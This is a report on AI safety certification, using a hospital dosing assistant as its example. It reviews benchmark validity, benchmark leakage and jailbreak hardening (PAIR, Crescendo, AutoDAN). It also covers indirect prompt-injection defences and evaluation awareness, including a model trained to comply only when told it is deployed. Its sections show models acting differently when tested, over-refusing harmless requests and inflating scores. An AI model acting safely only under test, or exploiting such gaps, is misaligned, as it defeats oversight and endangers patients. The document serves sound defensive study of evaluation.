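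The correction requires access to the model's internals and to the probability of each answer, so a hospital that rents its assistant over the internet can't apply it. A poorly chosen unsafe version could also fail in different ways from the original and rarely produce the answers that matter. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a question's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another. They also had to extrapolate from a set of questions to predict the risk on unseen ones.

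Forecasting partly answers Butler and Finelli's objection. It gets more information from each question than a count of clean trials does, and in these experiments it often worked across two or three orders of magnitude. But the forecaster has to assume that the trend continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and they drew both sets of questions from the same source. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so one unusual question can change its slope.

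For a certifier, the direction of the errors matters as much as their size. The forecasts of the worst request were too low 34% of the time, and a forecast that is too low can put a dangerous system under the threshold. A scheme could reasonably refuse or delay a certificate when a forecast predicts trouble at 50,000 conversations a day. To grant a certificate based on a favorable forecast, it would need a wide safety margin or failure data from a trial on a few wards.

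## Reviews of whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A laboratory that runs 300,000 trials without a failure can put a low upper limit on the assistant's failure rate for the kind of question it asked, but it still has to show that those questions measure safety. Several research groups have studied this problem since 2024, some by examining how people built the tests and others by comparing the scores of dozens of models across many tests.

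### A bias test that rewards careful reading

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, shows how a test can fall short on construct validity, which is how well it measures what it is meant to measure. One question mentions two of a doctor's patients, one slim and one obese, and asks which has had healthy habits recently. The passage doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the slim patient has relied on a stereotype. Other BBQ questions include facts that settle the answer, so a biased model can often get them right just by reading carefully.

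Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used rank correlation to compare how the benchmarks ordered the models. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, agreed more closely with rankings from reasoning tests than with those from other bias tests.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined the two kinds of BBQ question separately. Scores on the questions with added facts correlated with general capability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with it at −0.37. BBQ's creators presented the questions with added facts as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but Google DeepMind still reported scores on them as a safety metric. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

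These correlations describe differences between models, so they don't prove that BBQ can't detect bias. If all 53 models were equally biased, reading skill alone could determine their ranking. But a hospital that compared two vendors by this score would mostly learn which model reads better, and little about whether an assistant takes some patients' pain less seriously than others'.

### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

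The broadest review of safety tests is *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026). They searched major AI conferences and paper archives for titles and abstracts that combined "benchmark" with words such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", then removed irrelevant papers by hand. Two of them first coded ten benchmarks independently and discussed every disagreement. The whole team then divided up the rest, and another author checked each one. The team stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to make sure.

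| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses fixed, predefined data | 186 (89%) |
| Tests only known risks with predetermined triggers | 170 (81%) |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 (79%) |
| Tests isolated single exchanges | 143 (68%) |
| Distinguishes levels of harm | 36 (17%) |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 (7%) |

Another 33 benchmarks are designed to find new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate, such as new ways to persuade a model not to refuse a request. Only two are designed to find risks that nobody had foreseen.

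Some of these features are useful to a certifier, since fixed data and a pass rate make a result repeatable. The lack of severity levels is harder to defend, because if a rude reply and a reply recommending a fatal dose each count as one failure, the pharmacist can't tell from the score which kind of failure the assistant is prone to.

Yu and colleagues also show that a model with similar refusal rates on two topics can give harmful answers at very different rates in actual use. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 85% of test requests involving violence or extremism and 81% of those involving sexual content. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, violence came up in 0.8% of queries and sexual content in 5.9%. Multiplying each failure rate by how often the topic comes up gives about 1.2 harmful answers per 1,000 queries for violence and 11.5 for sexual content. Both results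 would pass an 80% refusal threshold. The estimate is rough because WildChat's users are not a representative sample, and many real queries on a topic are probably milder than the test requests.

A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave substandard answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, largely because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They stress that this is an estimate of exposure and that they observed no actual harm.

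They call their counts indicative trends, since other coders might classify some benchmarks differently. But a larger review, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), found similar weaknesses in language-model benchmarks of all kinds. It examined 445 benchmarks and found that about half of the papers discussed validity and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the 445 either used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

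Both reviews covered research papers, so they would normally miss a certifier's unpublished battery. Such a battery could be better than the published ones, but a buyer has no review that confirms this.

### Does any benchmark test the deployed system?

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical products built on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, which answers a doctor's question about a drug interaction at once. The other instructs the model to ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Because both products use the same model, testing the model alone cannot show which product is safer.

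To find out how much of this existing tests capture, two trained coders from outside the team scored 11 benchmarks, and later five more, on eight dimensions. A benchmark got 0 if it ignored the dimension, 1 if it covered it partly and 2 if it measured it explicitly. The dimensions were:

- clarifying vague requests
- letting users steer how the system works
- helping users check an answer
- remembering earlier parts of a conversation
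- maintaining a shared understanding with the user
- dividing the work of correcting mistakes between user and system
- adapting to the individual user
- reflecting a realistic workflow

The coders' agreement was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. None of the 16 benchmarks scored whether an answer helped the user check it, for instance by including a source or a statement of uncertainty. Only τ-bench, the customer-service test, received any credit for user control, with a score of 1.

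The benchmarks measure some things that matter in deployment. τ-bench got a 2 for realistic workflow, and CURATe, which tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user, got a 2 for adapting to the individual. But each benchmark covers only a small part of what matters, and even several combined would not test whether an assistant helps users check its answers. A nurse who can see which page of the drug guide a dose came from might catch a mistake, but an assistant gets no credit for showing the page on any of the 16 tests.

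The sample was small, and Vishwarupe and colleagues chose it themselves. Several of the benchmarks test general knowledge or reasoning, so their scores of zero are unsurprising. But SafetyBench is presented as a safety test, and it scored zero on seven of the eight dimensions. The dimensions come from research on how people work with computers, and the team accepts that a different starting point would have produced a different audit.

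They also collected 180 conversations from three models, testing each model under four sets of instructions. One set told the model to help users check its answers. With Claude Opus 4.7, this raised the average score for such help from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets. With only about 15 conversations per combination, the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large. A vendor that replaces the model can't assume that its tested instructions will still work.

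### Safety scores and general capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary tests of ability don't. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and calculated the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This gave each model a single capability score, which they compared with its results on safety tests, scored so that higher always meant safer.

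| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

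The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first three safety tests looked much like more tests of ability. About half of the safety benchmarks followed this pattern. Ren and colleagues called the risk "safetywashing", or presenting a more capable model as progress on safety. The negative correlations showed that more capable models could do worse on some safety tests.

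A test whose scores correlate highly with ability can still be useful. A more capable model probably does give better dosing answers, which is good for the pharmacist. But a high TruthfulQA score isn't evidence that the assistant resists pressure from a user who is wrong, because more capable models tended to resist it less in this study. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since random scores would also correlate poorly with ability.

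The models in that study are now old. More recent work suggests that "safety" covers several properties that don't rise and fall together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found three separate abilities. The first was strictness in refusing. The second, shared by TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, had almost no correlation with strictness (0.01). The third concerned harm that depends on context and correlated moderately with strictness (0.65). A model that refuses readily may therefore be no better at avoiding falsehoods.

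For AI agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks and no reliable sign of a common safety factor. An exploratory analysis grouped some agent-safety scores with capability and put a test of harmful tasks on the opposite side, but the pattern was too weak for a firm conclusion.

Desai and colleagues sorted 39 safety benchmarks into seven concepts, such as bias and refusal, and found that benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models differently. In some cases, tests with the same format agreed more than tests of the same concept. The weak agreement may mean that some tests are invalid, or that they measure different but equally legitimate kinds of bias. In either case, "tested for bias" on a certificate means little without the name of the test.

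Some test suites nevertheless average such results. HELM Safety combines five benchmarks into one number that readers commonly treat as a measure of a model's safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). If the benchmarks measure different things, two models can have the same average even though each does well where the other does poorly.

### How a public battery wears out

A battery that measured the right property when it was new can become less useful later. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reviews research that found many public benchmarks had become invalid because of leaked data or saturation, the point at which nearly every model gets a top score. Saturation is a problem for ranking models. If the high scores are genuine, it matters less to a certifier, who only needs to know whether a system is above the threshold.

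SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark, not a safety test, but its decline is unusually well documented. It was also linked to safety decisions, because OpenAI treated a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomous models (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model gets a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It passes if its fix satisfies automated tests that it can't see. Software engineers had already reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three reviewers for each, to remove the faulty ones.

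OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults survived the review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the checks rejected correct solutions because they required the repair to be written in a particular way. One check required a function name that the task never mentioned. In 18.8%, the checks tested for features that the task description had left out. The remaining faulty tasks had other problems.

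That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. A 90% certification threshold would reject that model and pass only those with lucky guesses or prior access to the answers.

The auditors looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, where checks that reject correct answers tend to show up. Checks that accept wrong answers would mostly be among the 362 tasks they didn't examine. In a safety battery, accepting wrong answers would be the more serious error because it lets a dangerous answer count as a pass.

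The tasks had also leaked. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's identification number. Developers routinely train on public code, so this could have happened without anyone cheating.

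Leakage also raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, it referred to a setting that the checks required but the task never mentioned, and linked that setting to a later release of the software. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting the score. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

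The same thing could happen to a public battery of 1,000 dosing questions. Suppose 700 of them end up in the training data, and the assistant gets all of those right but only 97% of the others. It would score 99.1% and pass a threshold of 99%, although its error rate on new questions is 3%, three times the maximum allowed.

Vendors can also optimise for a score without seeing the questions. If a battery scores single replies, a vendor has a reason to train its assistant to answer at once, even when it should first ask for the patient's weight. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, argue that such a question can be marked as evasive under ordinary scoring. They gave four models 91 prompts in which values conflicted, people could reasonably disagree or important information was missing. The models recognised the difficulty and handled it properly in only 13.7%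 of replies. Many of the failures looked acceptable by ordinary standards of helpfulness and safety. The study was a small pilot with artificial prompts, so the percentage is weak evidence about normal use.

### Repairs and what they cost

Keeping the questions private is the most direct protection against leakage. It also makes training for particular questions harder, though a vendor can still train for the general format. OpenAI recommends privately written tests, such as GDPval, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, but admits that this approach takes a lot of resources.

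A single certifier can compare every vendor fairly on a private battery, but a second laboratory can't rerun it without the questions. Outsiders also can't look for faulty items or check what the battery measures. Desai and colleagues had to leave out benchmarks whose data weren't public. A private battery also becomes less secret with use, because a company that runs its model over the internet receives every question the laboratory sends.

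Refreshing the questions limits the damage from leaks and keeps the test up to date with changes in use, such as a new drug or a different kind of attack. Yu and colleagues point to benchmarks that draw on current news and forums. But new questions make scores harder to compare over time. If the assistant scores 99.3% this year and 98.6% on next year's questions, either it has got worse or the questions have got harder. The laboratory can check by running the earlier version of the assistant on the new questions, but only if the vendor has kept that version. Reusing some questions in both years would also help, but those are the most likely to leak.

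An item audit repairs faulty questions and grading rules. Statistics can help decide where to look first. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a standard model in which the chance of a safe response depends on the system's safety, θ, the item's difficulty, b, and how sharply the item separates safer systems from less safe ones, a:

*Chance of a safe response = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

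If an item has difficulty 0 and two systems have θ of 1 and −1, then with an a of 2 the safer system responds safely 88% of the time and the other 12%. With an a of 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, so the item hardly distinguishes the systems and is worth checking for ambiguity or a wrong answer marked as correct. The method can miss an error that affects all systems in the same way, so experts still need to read a random sample of the items it doesn't flag.

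Removing bad items from a test makes its scores not exactly comparable with scores on the full version. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified percentages, for example, cover only the 484 of 500 tasks that work reliably on its own computers. A certifier that has stored every answer can recalculate old scores without the items removed after an audit, but if it rewords a question, it has to test every system again.

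Construct validity checks address tests that measure the wrong thing, a problem that keeping questions secret or writing new ones cannot fix. Ren and colleagues want developers to report how closely each new safety benchmark correlates with capability. A certifier could also check whether its bias test agrees more with other bias tests than with reasoning tests, as Desai and colleagues did. This requires results from many models and several tests of each property. If a test fails the check, the certifier may have to rename or replace it, and new certificates would then no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

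Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a profile that covers the model, its interactions with users and the conditions of use. Two vendors' profiles are harder to rank than two percentages, but the researchers argue that current practice too often puts comparability ahead of validity. They propose testing different models under the same fixed instructions to recover some comparability. A hospital would still need to test each vendor's product with the instructions used in practice.

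A certifier could combine several of these repairs by keeping its current questions private, replacing a share of them each year and publishing the retired ones with the systems' answers. Outsiders could then check what the retired questions measured, while vendors would still face questions they hadn't seen. The certificate would need to name the version of the battery, so that a hospital doesn't compare scores from different years as if they came from the same test.

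## Experiments on whether a pass holds for untested situations

A private battery with fresh questions still covers only a small part of what ward staff will type into the assistant. In the laboratory, researchers can study whether a model that behaves well on tested inputs also behaves well on others. They train a model to resist some attacks and then try different ones, change the format of a request without changing its meaning, or tell a model that it is taking a test.

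### A hardened model at three levels of scrutiny

Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training and draw out harmful answers. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that work. Developers lower it by hardening the model, which means repeatedly finding attacks that succeed and training the model to refuse them. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML, examines what a certifier would conclude about a hardened model at three levels of scrutiny.

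At the lowest level, the certifier uses the same kind of attack as the developer. The researchers trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, and attack success fell to safe levels within three rounds. This happened with both methods of training the attacker, one of which spread its attacks over several turns of conversation. The defender would therefore have passed a certification that tested only this kind of attack.

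The second level adds attacks that the developer didn't train against. The researchers used three known families of attack (PAIR, Crescendo and AutoDAN), which build their prompts in different ways, and hardened defenders against one family at a time. At least one in ten attacks from the other families still worked.

At the third level, the researchers hardened models against several attack families together. A model trained only to refuse attacks may start to refuse harmless requests too, so developers mix harmless examples into the training data. The researchers varied the proportion of these examples and judged each model on direct safety, refusal of harmless requests and robustness across attack families. No proportion they tried produced a model that passed all three checks. A certifier who ran only two of the checks could easily have missed the problem, because two of the three possible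 pairs passed models that were not robust.

Safety training can make a model refuse many more harmless requests. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two small Llama models on the prompts that most often drew harmful answers from them. Attack success fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but the models' refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Such a model might refuse to tell a nurse treating an overdose how much paracetamol is fatal. It would fail China's 5% limit on refusals if the question bank contained enough harmless questions of that kind.

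The ICML study proposes that developers report all three results together. It also proposes a new entry in the model card, the developer's document describing the model, that lists the attack families the model was hardened against. With that list, the pharmacist could at least see which families were missing.

### Defences that carry over to new attacks

Other experiments had better results on attacks outside the training data. *CHASE* (2026) also trained an attacker and a defender against each other for three rounds, then tested the defender on five other attacks. It scored the answers with StrongREJECT, on which a higher score means more harmful compliance. The average score fell from 0.272 after the first round to 0.115 after the third, which was 76% below the original model's score. PAIR remained the hardest attack to stop.

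In *CHASE*, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over the three rounds, while the average harm score of its attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.22. A certification scheme would therefore have recorded a decline in safety if it counted successful attacks, but an improvement if it measured average harm.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. A version trained only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. A version also trained on two types of jailbreak rejected 96.6%, and the two versions refused harmless requests about equally often. This is good evidence that a defence can generalise to attacks it was not trained on, although one type of attack could still succeed often despite the high average.

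AI agents face a different kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. *CoDeL* (2026) tested a defence on two suites of attacks that adapt to the defence. The attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time in one suite and 12.4% in the other, and the defence outperformed those it was compared with. But both suites build on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that the defender had trained on, so they tested new attacks only on familiar tasks. A hospital also could not accept a success rate of 12.4%, about one attack in eight, for an agent that reads incoming letters and can change prescriptions.

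*Antares-Smaug* (2026) shows how uneven the protection can be within a single model. The researchers hardened a model called Laya with 761 extra training examples and compared it with a control trained on the same number of extra examples without attacks.

| Type of attack | In the hardening data? | Success against the control | Success against the hardened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text | Yes | 20.0% | 0.4% |
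| Other injected sentences | No | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| Disguised text and false labels | No | 15.1% | 6.6% |
| Misleading descriptions and decoys | No | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Unusual characters and a new flooding attack | No | 25.4% | 20.2% |

Protection carried over well to new sentences, which resemble the injected text in the hardening data, but hardly at all to unusual characters. Even training on altered characters lowered the success rate of attacks that use them by only 5.8 percentage points.

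Hardening can therefore protect against some attacks that the developer never tried, but a pass doesn't show which ones. A certifier has to test other attack families to find out, and should report the results for each family separately.

### The same request in twenty formats

An ordinary user can also get past a model's safety training by accident, because small changes to a prompt sometimes change the answer. To support their case for statistical certification, Levy and Perl write that small changes in syntax make leading models switch between refusing a harmful request and answering it "at rates of 5–20 percent". The figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), which Perl also co-wrote, but the original experiment measured something else.

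Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 harmful requests from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They put each request into 20 formats, with differences such as capitalization, punctuation and the sentence introducing the task. They gave every version to 11 small to medium-sized models and had GPT-4o-mini grade the 35,200 answers. The gap between a model's safety scores in its best and worst formats was at least 5 percentage points for most models and reached 20 points for one, Mixtral 8x7B.

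The 5 to 20 percent is the spread of an average score across formats. A switching rate would count the individual requests whose outcome changed. Suppose a model refuses 144 of the 160 requests in one format and 136 in another. Its scores are 90% and 85%, a gap of 5 points. But if the second format turned 20 refusals into harmful answers and 12 harmful answers into refusals, the outcome changed for 32 requests, or 20% of them.

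The spread can also make the problem look worse than it usually is, because it compares the best of 20 formats with the worst. Two formats picked at random would normally be closer. When Stanovsky and colleagues compared pairs of formats, a median of 11 pairs out of 45 showed statistically significant differences. They also tested only publicly downloadable models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), not the leading models.

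Even a spread of 5 points can determine whether a system gets a certificate. If the threshold is 90%, a model that scores 92% in one format and 87% in another passes or fails depending on which format the assessor uses. Asking each question in several formats and applying the threshold to the worst result would be safer than fixing one format for everybody, because vendors would train for a fixed format. However, using 20 formats requires 20 times as many answers.

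Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks to approve AI systems. They contrast benchmarks with crash tests. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers can expect it to protect them at lower speeds, because they know how speed and construction affect the outcome. Nobody has a comparable theory of which changes to a prompt will affect a language model. The researchers would instead require human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses, and clear warnings to users for the rest.

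The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that a score from one format can be several points off, and a battery that samples many formats would largely correct for that. It doesn't compare test scores with the behaviour of any system in use. The comparison with crash tests is more troubling for a certifier because, without such a theory, they can't be sure that the 20 formats in the battery include the one that matters on the ward.

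### Recognising a test, saying so and behaving differently

Research on evaluation awareness covers three separate findings: a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, its output mentions this, and its behaviour changes as a result. A certificate is at risk only if the model's behaviour changes.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs that models internally recognize evaluations, using six openly available models from four families, including Qwen3, Olmo3 and Gemma4. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. In every model, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.7, which means that, given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the evaluation prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

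The information is therefore present in the models, but a probe can find information that a model never uses. The probe may also respond to a feature that is correlated with testing. For example, if most of the evaluation prompts were multiple-choice questions, a probe that detected multiple-choice questions would do well.

Models mention tests less often than the probes suggest. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much a note about a donation biased models' answers, and also searched their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. Most models showed little or no clear sign. Many wrote that the note was an attempt to manipulate them, but the researchers did not count this as recognising a test. For some commercial models, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out such remarks. A certifier should therefore not treat the absence of these remarks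 as proof that a model did not suspect a test.

To change the models' awareness of testing directly, the same researchers reran the experiment on some of them with an added sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. In almost all of these models, the bias fell and remarks about testing became more common. A fall in bias is the dangerous result for a certifier, because it makes a system look better in the test than it is in use. If the hospital's assistant reacted the same way, it might resist a nurse's wrong suggestion during the assessment but accept it on the ward.

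This is causal evidence about the effect of explicitly announcing a test, but the announcement may simply work as an instruction to be careful. The evidence doesn't show how much behaviour changes when a model works out for itself that it is being tested. In the models that *Value Leakage* compared, answers whose reasoning mentioned a test were also less biased without the announcement, but something else about those answers could have caused the difference.

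### Two systems that agree on every test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the worry about recognition into a formal argument. It has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. Systems can base their behaviour on some signal that goes along with testing.
3. There are two different systems that behave identically in every tested situation but differently in some others.

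No test of this kind can therefore distinguish the two systems. Both produce the same results with the same probabilities, so any rule for interpreting the results would do no better than guessing. If one system is safe everywhere and the other only during tests, they are equally likely to pass.

The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the third assumption. If two systems agree on every tested situation, the tests can't distinguish them, almost by definition. How likely such a pair is in practice remains an open question. The signal can be subtle, and the system need not intend to deceive. For example, the argument also applies to an assistant that gives good doses only when the question states the patient's weight, if every test question states it.

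Santos-Grueiro illustrates the argument with simulated agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid where some squares contain deadly lava. Blue guardrails always mark the safe bridge in the test layouts, but they are there only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe path where guardrails are plentiful and a risky shortcut where they are not. Each agent crossed the grid 100,000 times under each set of conditions.

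| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids lava everywhere | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes a shortcut when guardrails are scarce | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The dangerous agent did slightly better in the test. With 8 failures in 100,000 trials, the usual statistical method gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.014% on its failure rate. The rate in use was more than 3,000 times as high. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to grids with guardrails.

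Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B to show that a language model can behave differently in evaluation and deployment. The model learned to reply with a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. It produced only labels and no harmful content. After training on about 1,500 examples, it chose the right label every time on new requests.

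The model failed when the announcements were paraphrased. Over 2,880 such trials, it gave the right label in 15.9% and neither label in two thirds. When it did give a label, it nearly always chose "refuse", even if the announcement meant deployment. The model had learned to react to particular words rather than to the idea of a test.

Santos-Grueiro correctly argues from this experiment that ordinary training methods don't reliably exclude such switches. But the training data rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often one develops when nobody wants it. The switch's failure on paraphrases is mildly encouraging for certifiers, since a switch that depends on exact wording may stop working when the wording of the tests varies.

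### What a pass still shows

Test evidence still has considerable value under this argument, and Santos-Grueiro explicitly rejects the conclusion that testing is useless or that good behaviour implies deception. One dangerous answer shows that a system can fail, and a pass is evidence against many kinds of fault.

Suppose that before the assessment the pharmacist is 90% confident that the assistant is sound. She gives an 8% chance to an ordinary fault that would show up in tests and a 2% chance to a concealed fault that appears only outside them. The battery passes every sound assistant, 5% of those with an ordinary fault and every assistant with a concealed fault. After a pass, she should be about 97.4% confident that the assistant is sound. The chance of an ordinary fault falls to 0.4%, while the chance of a concealed fault rises slightly to 2.2%. Repeating the battery would not lower the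 chance of a concealed fault, because an assistant with one always passes.

How much this matters also depends on what the certificate claims. In a 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu argue that governance frameworks now ask for evidence that a system has no hidden objectives, although the usual tests observe only its outputs. The hospital needs to know only how often the assistant gives dangerous answers to its staff, and it can estimate this without determining the model's objectives.

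### Tests drawn from real use

The most direct reply to the argument is to make the tests resemble real use as closely as possible. In the lava example, 100,000 runs with guardrails did not expose the dangerous agent, but five layouts drawn at random from real use would have had about a 96% chance of exposing it.

Santos-Grueiro gives a formula that supports this reply. Let V be the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any given behaviour. Let I be the information that the system's inputs carry about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units (nats), with testing and use equally likely beforehand. Then:

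*V ≤ √(2 × I)*

If the inputs carry no information about the setting, I is 0 and behaviour can't differ between testing and use. If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1, so an assistant that fails in 1% of tests would fail at most 11% of the time in use. Reducing the possible difference to one percentage point would require an I of 0.00005.

If a battery were as easy to recognise as the prompts in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, with an AUROC of 0.7, the formula would allow a difference of at least 22 points. The formula only gives a limit, and the actual difference could be much smaller or zero. But to rely on the formula, a certifier would have to make the tests nearly indistinguishable from real use.

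The hospital could come close to testing real use for typed questions by collecting a random sample of what its nurses ask, including spelling mistakes, and running it through the assistant with the normal instructions and records. This would also address much of the problem of formats. Testing an agent that acts on its own is harder. If the assistant can order medicines, testers have to stop the orders from reaching the pharmacy, and the assistant may be able to tell from a blocked or simulated ordering system that it is being tested. A sample from this year also can't include questions about drugs introduced next year.

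### Evidence from inside the model

A certifier can also examine a system's internal activity. Two systems that give identical answers may differ internally, and an evaluator who can read that activity may then be able to tell them apart even when behavioural tests can't. Santos-Grueiro recommends collecting such evidence but does not claim that present tools are good enough for firm guarantees. It is still unclear how to show that a particular internal pattern reflects safe behaviour in general rather than just a reaction to the test.

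Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models that behave safely in ordinary tests but remain vulnerable to changes in their internal activity. Testing outputs alone would miss this weakness, but an examiner who altered the internal activity could find it. How much the weakness matters depends on who has access to the model. Nurses can't alter the assistant's internal activity by typing questions, but a vendor that retrains the model might bring the weakness out.

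A certifier would need an agreement with the developer to make these checks on a rented model. With that access, a laboratory could run a probe over its battery before the assessment and rewrite the questions that the model's internal activity most clearly marks as tests.

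## Experiments on whether a pass survives later training

A certificate describes the version the laboratory tested, but the vendor will keep training the assistant afterwards. Experiments show that such training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the training data are harmless and the model's scores on ordinary tasks do not fall.

### What can change after the assessment

A change to any part of a certified application can change the answers that staff receive.

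| Part | Example of a change | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The vendor trains the assistant to handle billing | The vendor or the model's developer |
| System prompt, the standing instructions | The hospital asks for shorter answers | The vendor or the hospital |
| Tools | The assistant can now order medicines as well as look them up | The vendor or the hospital |
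| Memory | The assistant stores a note about how one ward prefers to dose | The staff who use it |
| Retrieved data | The drug guide's publisher changes a maximum dose | An outside company |

Memory and retrieved data change through ordinary use. The version number on the certificate can therefore stay the same while the assistant's behaviour changes.

Changes to the weights are the hardest to reverse. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) contrasts them with retrieved data. If the assistant retrieves a harmful document, someone can delete it, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. The vendor could go back to an older copy of the weights, but would lose everything the assistant has learned since.

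### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers usually adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which as few as ten harmful examples compromised a model's safety training, and others in which harmless data also weakened it. They set out to find which harmless examples weaken it.

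Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 randomly chosen examples from Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They tested both models on harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark before and after fine-tuning. The share of requests answered harmfully rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama.

The researchers also chose examples by the size of their gradient, which measures how strongly an example pushes the model's weights to change. The 3,000 examples with the largest gradients raised the rate of harmful answers to 18.4% and 15.1%. The same number with medium-sized gradients raised it only to 5.8% and 4.9%.

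The large-gradient examples stood out for their format rather than their content. Many were classification tasks or closed questions, and their answers averaged 11.5 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 54.6 in the middle group. Bach and colleagues suggest that a model that usually writes long answers has to change a lot to give short ones, and that this moves it back towards its state before safety training. Their measurements fit that explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, teaching the hospital's assistant to reply with short billing codes could weaken its refusals.

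### Ability and safety after four rounds of training

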